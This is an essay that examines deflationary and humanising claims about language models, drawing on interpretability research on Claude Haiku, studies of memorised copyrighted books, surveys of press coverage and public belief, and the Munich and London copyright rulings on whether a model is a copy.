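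The mechanism also explains an error. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. The "known person" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised the name, and partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known person" and "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors.

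These results contradict the idea that a model has no internal state relevant to whether it can answer. That state tracks something closer to familiarity than to truth. In the Karpathy example, the model recognized the name but still gave a false answer. The weak version of claim 3 is unaffected, since fluent output can still be false. The account of the mechanism also has gaps. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

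### Counting characters to place a line break

Many emails, court rulings and computer programs have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to predict where the lines break. It receives only a list of token numbers, with no character counts, so it can't see when a line is full as a person can. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Haiku predicts these breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that by the third line Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly.

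In their main example, the limit was 50 characters and the line already had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters including the space before it and the full stop. Haiku broke the line, and the graph showed four quantities behind that choice:

- the number of characters so far (42)
- the width of earlier lines (about 50)
- the number of characters remaining (about 8)
- the length of the word it was about to write (10)

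Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. When they removed the count information, Haiku became much worse at predicting line breaks but barely worse at predicting other tokens.

The count is approximate, and a probe early in the model could read it with a typical error of about five characters. Several attention units estimate the remaining space by comparing the count with the line width, each at a slightly different distance. One of them alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together they could.

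Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to create an illusion. In records of changes to computer code, the symbol "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. When they inserted it into the prose example, some of the attention units that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code. The model counts using patterns it learned from its training text.

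"Predicting the next token" describes this task exactly, but Haiku did it by counting, subtracting and comparing. That contradicts the strong version of claim 1 about as directly as any experiment could. It doesn't affect Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, because line length is a matter of form.

Some details remain unexplained, including how Haiku arrives at one line width when earlier lines differ in length. It is also unclear how far the result extends to other models and quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examined three small open-weight models for the same kind of representation of four other quantities, such as the depth of nested brackets. The patterns were similar when a model could compute the quantity from individual tokens, but more complicated or incoherent when it had to combine information from across the text. *Chasing the Counting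 Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal replication, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs cover only a small fraction of the mechanism. A few well-tested counterexamples are still enough to refute the strong version of claim 1, because it allows no exceptions. But they can't be used to estimate how often a model plans or reasons in steps, and the prompts on which tracing failed could involve more or less word association than the successful ones.

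The imitation is also far from exact. By the researchers' measure, the features failed to reproduce 21.7 per cent of the neurons' output in Haiku. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the neurons with features. The most likely next token then matched the original model's only half the time, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest predictions. Small errors in one layer grow in later layers. For one request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms, and the researchers could not tell what had made Haiku refuse.

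The graphs also do not explain why a model attends to one part of the text rather than another. When Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, it picked "B", which was 1945. The graph showed only that information had moved from option B to the answer. It left out how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, the step that determined where it attended.

Interventions make up for some of this, but some are stronger tests than others. The researchers hold some layers fixed when they change a feature, so effects within those layers match the graph by design. Changes in the final output, such as "Sacramento" or the rewritten line of verse, are better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues rely on them most.

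Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. Anthropic released tracing tools for open-weight models in May 2025 and said in its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Most of the later work uses small models. The software library *Circuit-Tracer (2025)* has been tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models (2026)* extends the method to a four-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, but human experts still have to work out the final circuit from the graph. The most detailed evidence about a commercial system therefore still concerns Haiku, which is now two years old.

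## How much training text the weights hold

Tracing a circuit can show how a model works out a sum or a rhyme, but not how much of its training text someone could recover from its weights. Lawyers in copyright cases have given two opposite answers to that question. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that writers who sue AI companies describe models as giant copying machines that store their works and recombine them. This is claim 4a, that the weights are an archive. The companies answer with claim 4b, that the weights hold no training text. In one case Anthropic told the court that its model stores numbers representing "statistical correlations", and "not the texts of the training data". *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) quotes this passage and argues that it is incomplete.

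### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann use "memorisation" only for a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of one specific piece of training data. This excludes much of what people might loosely call copying. When a user asked ChatGPT for pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town, it produced a recognisable Darth Vader. No such picture existed to memorise, so ChatGPT must have combined things it had learned separately. The pictures might still raise a different copyright problem.

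Regurgitation means that a model outputs a near-exact copy of training data. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause. Both happen when a model produces text, whereas memorisation happens during training. A company that adds a filter to its chatbot can therefore reduce regurgitation without changing what the model has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which kept whole scanned books in its database but permanently withheld one page in ten from its search results.

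A model can also have memorised a text that nobody yet knows how to extract. Similarly, the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried papyrus scrolls that are too fragile to unroll, but they still contained their texts when scholars recently began to read them with computer imaging.

### Why the weights cannot be a complete archive

In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said that the company had squeezed two billion images, totaling 100 terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, quote the remark as an example of what computer scientists mean by compression. A file that size has room for only one or two bytes per image, the space needed to store one or two letters, so it cannot have been an archive of all the images.

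A similar calculation is possible for language models. Lemley and Cooper cite an estimate by John Morris and colleagues that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could memorise 252 billion bits. If it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, for every 60 tokens. The estimate comes from small models trained under special conditions, and Lemley and Cooper warn against applying it to language models in general. But the weights could hold all the training text only if the estimate were too low by a factor of roughly a hundred.

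This is a strong argument that the weights don't hold the whole training text, but it has no bearing on whether they hold a particular book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters and, even uncompressed, would take up less than a hundred-thousandth of those 252 billion bits.

### What the probability of a passage shows

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and calculating the probability that it will continue with the exact words of the original. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

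p = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x₅₀)

where each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the text before it. The number of attempts needed for an even chance of seeing the passage at least once is log(0.5) / log(1 − p). For a passage of 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, small differences in the individual probabilities have a huge effect:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts for an even chance |
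|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 60% | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 0.5% | about 134 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 800 trillion |

A probability of 0.5% is therefore far higher than chance. Guessing among about fifteen tokens at each step, as in the Canberra example, would produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts. A model that produces it once in 200 attempts must be using information about the passage. When researchers run the model on its own, with no retrieval, that information can come only from the prompt or the weights.

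The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that the text a model reproduces comes from the prompt. He joked that a toothpick also infringes copyright, since someone who measures it in just the right way and converts the result into letters can find any newspaper article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in that case is in the measuring instructions. To demonstrate a bad test of memorisation, they told ChatGPT to repeat the opening lines of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and then a parody they had just written about spices and a diner. It repeated both equally well, so repeating the real lines was no evidence that it had memorised them. In a proper test, the prompt does not include the passage the model has to produce.

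Some text is also easy to predict without memorising a particular source. For example, anyone who knows the names of the American states can list them alphabetically. A convincing study therefore has to show that the same test fails on text the model has never seen.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues ran such a study on 14 open-weight models. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta and others had used for training. They chose 100 at random. The other 100 included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

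Cooper and colleagues used software that gave the model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 50. The model didn't have to generate any text, because the software used its probabilities for the real next tokens. The software repeated this every ten characters, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. They then calculated how much of each book lay within at least one extracted passage.

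The controls support this threshold. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after its training. Apart from the copyright notice, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose training data excluded whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only passages they could extract were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned these from other sources.

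Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, as far as this test could detect, but there were large exceptions. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It shows how much of each book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, or at least every second attempt:

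| Model | Book | At least 1 in 100 | At least 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

At the study's threshold of 1 in 1,000, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 per cent of the Harry Potter book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

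How much of a book a model memorises depends on the developer's choices as well as on the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4 and 6 per cent. Within the Llama family, larger models usually memorised more than smaller ones, and newer versions more than older ones of similar size. Deflationary accounts based on early models may have become less accurate about copying as the models improved.

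These figures are minimums. Cooper and colleagues could extract about an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 per cent with 800. The test also requires an exact match, so a passage with one changed comma counts as a failure.

However, a high score in this test doesn't mean that a user could read the book by asking for it, because the researchers had to supply real text from the book before every passage. They therefore also tried to get the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B in one run, starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D". Continuing almost entirely from its own output, the model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting and spelling. Lemley and Cooper report that the same method produced hundreds of pages of *1984*,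 but that *Sandman Slim* turned into a different story within a few sentences. Researchers have also obtained long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models.

### Why an average misleads

Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate averaged only about 0.6 per cent over random passages from Books3. AI companies cite low averages like this when they call memorisation a rare bug. But in a collection of 1,000 books of equal length, the average would be 0.6 per cent whether the model had memorised six books completely and nothing of the other 994, or a few hundred words of every book. The average therefore doesn't show whether a particular author's book was memorised in full, which would greatly change that author's complaint.

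General statements about how much models memorise have the same problem. Lemley and Cooper mention estimates from 0.1 to 10 per cent of training passages, and each estimate depends on the model, the text and the method of extraction. The 200 books can't provide a better general figure, because half of them weren't chosen at random.

Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG has a similar weakness, since it suggests that the whole picture is equally blurred. Cooper and Grimmelmann propose a JPEG with some blurry parts and some perfectly sharp ones, which fits the results for *Sandman Slim* and *Harry Potter* much better.

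### Does a model contain what it can reproduce?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a text contains it. The text comes out of the model and was not in the prompt, so it must have been in the weights. They don't think it matters that nobody can read it there. Nobody can read a PDF by looking at the bytes on a disk either, but people still say the disk contains the document.

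They concede that the comparison with a disk is imperfect. A disk keeps each file in its own place and has an index of its files, whereas a model has no index and each of its weights can contribute to many different outputs. Researchers generally cannot find which weights encode a particular passage or list everything that a model has memorised.

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that weights encode information about the training data, and that some kinds of model could contain copies. But they argue that reconstructing a text from a model does not by itself establish that the model contains a copy, because the person doing it contributes prior knowledge and effort. They point out that Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by using prompts from the novel. A PDF reader, by contrast, opens any file the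 same way, whatever its user knows about the contents.

They offer three comparisons. An encrypted PDF holds all the information in the original, but it is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key. An expert may be able to reconstruct a deleted file from a hard drive, which is different from finding the file still there. Scientists have reconstructed pictures from scans of people's brains, but this does not show that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

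The comparison with brain scans is the weakest of the three. As Lemley and Cooper reply, those reconstructions use a separate system, already trained on images, to fill in what the scan lacks. In an extraction test, however, the model produces the text itself. The comparison with an encrypted file also fits *Harry Potter* poorly, because the "key" is a few words that anyone can find on the first page.

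The objection has more force for passages near the threshold. If a model produces the right words once in 1,000 attempts, somebody has to know the book to recognise them. Picking one output from 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, while specifying 50 tokens of ordinary prose from scratch would take about 195 bits at the rate in the Canberra example. Most of the information therefore still comes from the model, but only someone who already has the text can recover it, so the model does not store it the way a library stores a book.

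The two sides are also closer than their papers' titles suggest. Cooper, who co-wrote all three works defending the link between extraction and memorisation, now argues, together with Lemley, that courts will probably find a copy in a model only where extraction is straightforward. Courts in Germany and England have already disagreed about whether particular models contain copies, and regulators face a related question about personal data.

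Much of the dispute comes from the word "contains", which can mean at least four things. For Llama 3.1 70B, the answers are:

| Possible meaning of "contains" | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can point to the weights that hold the text | No | No |
| The model can write out nearly the whole book from its opening words | Yes | No |
| The model can reproduce passages when given the text just before them | Yes, about 96% of the book | Less than 0.4% |
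| Training on the book left some information in the weights | Yes | Probably |

The last answer for *Sandman Slim* is uncertain. In the failed attempt to extract the book, the model correctly named the hero, James Stark, whose name was not in the prompt, but it could have learned the name from a review.

Anthropic's statement that a model stores correlations and not texts is accurate in the first of these senses. It can be wrong in the second and third, because correlations strong enough to determine almost every next word of a text are a way of storing it.

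## What the press says and what the public believes

Most people form their ideas about language models from news stories, conversation and the chatbots themselves. They don't read court filings, where lawyers in a copyright case choose words like "copy" and "correlation" carefully because the result may depend on them. Researchers have counted how often journalists write about AI as if it were a person, and pollsters have asked the public how a chatbot produces an answer. There is much less evidence on how often the press repeats the deflationary slogans.

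### Humanising language in papers and headlines

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured humanising language with the help of a language model. Their software takes a sentence about a technical object, such as "the system" or "the model", and replaces those words with a gap. An older model called RoBERTa then calculates how likely each pronoun is to fill it:

A = log(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

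A score of 0 means that "he" or "she" is as likely as "it", and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. In a random sample of sentences the average was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. By this measure, most technical writing doesn't treat its subject as a person.

The researchers scored abstracts from about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics and 55,000 in computational linguistics. Average scores rose between 2007 and 2023 in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than others. The headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news stories that cited the papers scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time.

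The scores broadly matched the judgements of two of the researchers, who labelled 400 sentences by hand, but some individual scores are odd. The sentence "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes" contradicts claim 5, yet it scores as highly humanising because writers mostly discuss whether people think.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 news articles from 18 popular free websites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used software to label the role AI played in each of 49,120 sentences, and counted a sentence as potentially humanising if it described AI as thinking or speaking. The number of such sentences rose from 190 before the release to 1,011 after it, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22 to 2.33 per cent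 because total coverage grew even faster.

Lin cites this study as evidence of a shift towards humanising and danger-centred coverage. The share of articles with language about danger did rise, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The number of humanising sentences also rose, but their share fell. Part of that fall had little to do with chatbots, because more than a fifth of the earlier humanising sentences belonged to a single cliché about image generators, in which a website showed "what AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age.

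Two coders also read samples of these sentences and agreed on only 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 59.5 per cent of the later ones. The coder with a background in computer science tended to treat phrases such as "machine learning" as established technical terms, while the social scientist thought they described a machine as a person. Because the coders disagreed so often, small changes in the measured amount of humanising language are weak evidence of a real change.

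Other counts depend just as heavily on the definition. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5 per cent of articles centred on language models presented the technology as an agent, something that acts by itself, but only 8.8 per cent did so in explicitly mental terms.

The largest search, which also found the least humanlike language, was by Jeanine Elise Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith. They looked through more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for verbs such as "thinks" and "knows" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". News From The States reported that Mackiewicz and Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, were surprised to find that journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms. In context, even "learns" did not always treat it like a person. According to SciTechDaily, the team would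 still like to know whether infrequent uses have "an outsized effect" on readers. Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It’s Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous* could give readers the opposite impression of the result, since it begins by saying that people speak of AI in human terms more and more often.

None of these studies counted deflationary slogans. The Argument may be right that "papers love printing" the next-word claim, but it offers examples and no count. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample would be poorly suited to counting these slogans because it leaves out subscription titles such as The New Yorker and The Atlantic, where Chiang and Harper published.

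### Slogans in print

Individual examples show which version of an account reached readers, but not how common the account is. In March 2023, Route Fifty (2023), a news site for state and local government, published an explanation by a researcher who studies search systems, which said that language models "figure out what word is likely to come next". This is the weak version of claim 1, which is accurate.

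Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, had gone further a month earlier. It advised readers to "think of autocomplete" when they think of ChatGPT, and concluded that, seen this way, ChatGPT "doesn't know anything at all". That conclusion does not follow from how the model produces its output, and the probes that recovered places and dates from Llama 2 count against it, at least if "know" means having the information. The same article passed on the description "glorified cut and paste", which is the strong version of claim 4a. The description is wrong as a general account, because most of the models Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised little or nothing of most books.

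In *Morning Consult's Mistrust and Misunderstanding (2023)*, also from that March, an interviewee named Auchincloss said of AI: "It can't reason about the world. It is a word prediction algorithm." The second sentence describes the output correctly but is no evidence for the first. In a 2025 article in The Atlantic, Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, but no experiment on current models could support the prediction that they never will.

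Humanising examples are just as easy to find. Poynter criticised a New York Times headline, "Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)". The headline was defensible as a description of what GPT-3 could produce, and it fits the weak version of claim 5. The word "argue" goes beyond that description if it implies that GPT-3 had a view to defend.

News about interpretability research can have the same problem. Brown University headlined its press release on the plausibility experiments with the question of whether language models "understand" the real world. The experiments showed that activations differ between unlikely and impossible events, but gave only preliminary evidence that a model uses the difference. A reader who took the headline as a yes would believe something the researchers had not shown. MIT made a similar leap in the other direction. The headline of its release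 on the Manhattan taxi models said that generative AI lacks a coherent understanding of the world, but the evidence came from small models trained on routes and game moves.

Corrections can introduce new errors. SMACNA, an American trade association for sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors, told its members in its *January AI Reality Check* (2026) that chatbots do not look answers up in a database. It explained that models do not store information as full sentences "any more than the human mind does", and that they create each response from scratch, "again like people do". The statement about storage is close to the strong version of claim 4b, which the extraction of a whole Harry Potter book contradicts. The comparisons with people add claim 5. The article was right about the database and went on to mention a difference between AI and humans, but it replaced one simplification with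 two others.

### What people think happens when they ask a question

SMACNA was responding to an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. Searchlight published the data, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the questions about how chatbots work.

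| What the AI does when it answers | Share of adults | Nearest account |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | The weights as an archive (4a) |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Next-word prediction (weak version of 1) |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | None; this describes some older chatbots |
| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% | None |

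Most of the public did not choose the next-word explanation, though it may be familiar to people who read essays about AI. Two-thirds chose an explanation in which the text exists before a user asks a question. Regular users did no better than everyone else. Among them, 44 per cent chose the database and 27 per cent chose next-word prediction.

Only 39 per cent of the public said AI learned to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought programmers had written rules for it. Fifty-one per cent knew that "hallucination" means a model makes things up, and 21 per cent thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind.

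The database answer is understandable, because many products now retrieve web pages before they answer, and someone who sees links has good reason to think that the chatbot looked something up. Even then, the model writes a new text with those pages in its input rather than finding an exact answer and passing it on. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content* tested ChatGPT's search tool by asking it to identify the sources of quotations that Google or Bing could find easily, and the results were "not promising for news publishers". A poll that distinguished a model from a product with a search tool would better show what people misunderstand.

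Lin cites smaller studies that found similar confusion. Brachman and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbot users confused generating text with searching for it, and Jones and colleagues found that users misunderstood what the different kinds of memory in a product store.

News coverage is probably not the main source of the database idea. Pew Research Center (2025) found that only 8 per cent of people whose web browsing it examined had visited a news article that dealt with AI in depth, although the data did not include mobile apps or television. How people use chatbots seems a likelier cause. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that people in a later Pew survey mainly used them to search for information. In that survey, 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. The Searchlight figures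 may therefore be out of date, but regular users' answers in 2025 give little reason to think that more use alone would make the database idea less common.

There is less polling evidence on whether people see AI as humanlike. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a survey of 353 US adults from September 2025. In it, 37 per cent said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47 per cent said it does not, and the rest were unsure. The small sample gave a margin of error of 6.8 points.

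People's choice of words is even weaker evidence of what they believe. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees in the United States and India talked about what chatbots "think" or "read" because they had no other words for what happens. So someone who says that a chatbot "thinks" may or may not believe claim 5.

### Nearly twelve thousand metaphors

Multiple-choice questions force people to pick from a pollster's list. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people supply their own comparisons. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". After removing answers that resembled ChatGPT's own, among others, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 by hand. Eight of them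 bear on the popular accounts:

| Metaphor | Share | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Library | 5% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

None of the 20 groups is about predicting words. Some respondents did think of it, including one who wrote that AI is "a computer predicting the next word". But the question asked for a metaphor, and that isn't one, so the method would miss many people who hold that view. The search engine and the library together account for 14 per cent. Both became less common over the period, so the idea of AI as a store of answers may have been fading, although the database was still the most popular choice in the Searchlight poll a year later.

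Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, using a version of AnthroScore. "AI is a teacher" counts as humanising because "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher". The share of humanising metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. The researchers also compared the wording with lists of words that people associate with warmth and competence. Warmth scores rose by 41 per cent, while competence scores fell by 8 per cent.

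These scores are useful for averages but unreliable for single answers. For example, the software scored the answer that mentioned next-word prediction as warm, even though the respondent added that the computer "has no understanding".

The researchers then compared the metaphors with each person's trust in AI. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as strongly as frequent use did, and human-likeness less strongly. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less.

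The link between humanising AI and trusting it is not simple. Men's metaphors were less human-like than those of women and non-binary people, yet men trusted AI more. When the researchers considered the metaphor groups alone, both "library" and "friend" were associated with higher trust, so a person can trust AI too much without imagining a mind behind it. Each person took part only once, so the data cannot show whether a metaphor makes people trust AI or whether people who already trust it choose friendlier comparisons.

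### Should public explanations stay simple?

Defenders of simple deflationary language think it protects people. They argue that people who picture a chatbot as autocomplete will check what it writes and be less likely to treat it as a friend. *In defense of stochastic parrots* supports the parrot as a useful metaphor for how language models work, and Poynter recommended the autocomplete comparison to counter hype.

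The danger these writers have in mind is worth taking seriously. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list 21 concerns about humanising AI, including false beliefs and emotional effects. But they also give a reason to doubt the remedy. Fluent language creates an impression of a mind, much as some rock formations seem to have faces, and people may still respond to the writer as a person even when they know it is a computer. They recommend describing the particular capacities a system has shown, which takes more work than repeating either kind of slogan.

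The metaphor study addresses one part of the defence, the connection between how people picture AI and how much they trust it. It does not test whether hearing a deflationary explanation changes that picture, or measure emotional dependence. The poll doesn't fill the gap. Mishra suspects that people who believe the database explanation trust chatbots too much, but does not report whether the people who chose next-word prediction were more likely to know that chatbots make things up. The poll's data are public, so someone could check this.

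The Argument's charge of highbrow misinformation is about a different group, well-read people who accept the next-word account and conclude that AI cannot do much. The poll suggests that this group is a minority, but it does not show how large the group is, because its next-word option is the weak version of claim 1, which is correct, and people could choose it whether or not they thought a model could plan or reason. Kelsey Piper's evidence on this point is anecdotal. In Piper's experience, journalists and sociologists are mostly scornful of AI, while economists and programmers have seen it do things they knew were hard. One reader replied that their inbox is full every day of writers announcing how big a deal AI is.

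The two sides disagree less than they appear to about what to tell the public, because the defenders can give their warning using only weak versions of the claims. A chatbot can state falsehoods fluently, whatever computations take place inside it, and about half of the adults in the Searchlight poll did not know this. An explanation could include this fact without adding that the chatbot "only" predicts words or knows nothing, which The Argument objects to and the experiments contradict.

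## Copyright cases: is the model a copy or a set of statistics?

Whether a language model is more like an archive or a set of statistics matters most directly in copyright law. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright infringement lawsuits over generative AI. Most concern the copies companies make to train a model, or the text and pictures the model produces.

A few cases also concern the model itself. If the weights legally contain a copy of a book, a company that downloads them makes another copy, even if nobody asks for a page of the book. If the weights contain only information from which a copy could be made, an answer that reproduces the book may still infringe, but the model probably does not. Companies that publish their weights therefore have a particular interest in claim 4b, that the weights hold no training text. According to Lemley and Cooper, courts paid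 little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when judges in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, on whether a model can be a copy.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known authors. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

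According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued in its defence that its models do not store or copy specific training data, and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the training text as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because their prompts cause them. This defence draws a legal conclusion from claim 4b. The statement about patterns is accurate, but the patterns can include a particular song.

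On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich ruled for GEMA on almost every point. It compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and decided that the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Its test was cruder than the one Cooper and colleagues used on books, because it lacked calculated probabilities and control texts. But the conclusion is sound, because a simple request does not contain the words of a song.

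German law defines a reproduction as any physical form of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or indirectly. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, by the law firm CMS, the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. It was enough that the model could turn those values back into recognisable lyrics. In Taylor Wessing's translation, the court said "it can remain open how memorization works in detail". Nor did it matter to the court whether the process was called storing or, as OpenAI preferred, reflecting patterns.

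The court therefore needed to know whether the model had memorised the songs, but it didn't need to choose between the two descriptions of the mechanism. Memorisation also decided whether the European exception for text and data mining applied. That exception allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that mining could extract information about syntax, common terms and the relations between meanings, and that this information could end up in a model's parameters. But it held that taking in whole lyrics went further, so the exception did not apply.

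Applying the four questions shows fairly clearly that the ruling did not depend on an error about language models. The court relied on the weak version of claim 4a, that near-exact copies of some training texts are recoverable from the weights, and that version is correct. Without it, GEMA would have lost its claim about the model, though it could still have won on the outputs.

OpenAI's case was also not entirely consistent. CMS reports that the company described memorising and reproducing lyrics as rare errors. A model can make that error only if it has kept enough information to reproduce the song. The court also used the description against OpenAI, reasoning that songwriters could hardly have consented to something that even OpenAI did not regard as normal use.

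The ruling is under appeal, according to Lemley and Cooper. The same chamber has since applied its reasoning to Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Conventus Law reports that the chamber again found that memorisation in the model was a reproduction, in this case of six compositions. The same judges decided both cases, so the second ruling does not independently confirm the first.

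### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images and does not predict tokens. Stability had trained the model outside the United Kingdom, so Getty argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country.

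The judge, Joanna Smith, adopted the experts' account that such models "learn the statistics of patterns" and do not store their training images. The training collection took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, so storing the whole collection in the weights would have required compressing it about 64,000 times. As with language models, the difference in size rules out a complete archive but not the storage of particular pictures.

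Smith accepted that an image model can memorise something that appears very often in its training data, such as a watermark, but found no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's copyright works. English law counts storage in any medium as copying, including storage in the cloud, but Smith reasoned that an object cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. In an earlier case involving Sony, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data.

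The two rulings differ in at least three ways:

| | Munich | London |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests | None that the model had memorised any of Getty's works |
| Legal test | Can people perceive the work through the model, at least indirectly? | Has the model ever stored or contained a copy? |
| Technical description | Left open | The model learns statistics and does not store training images |
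| Is the model a copy? | Yes | No |

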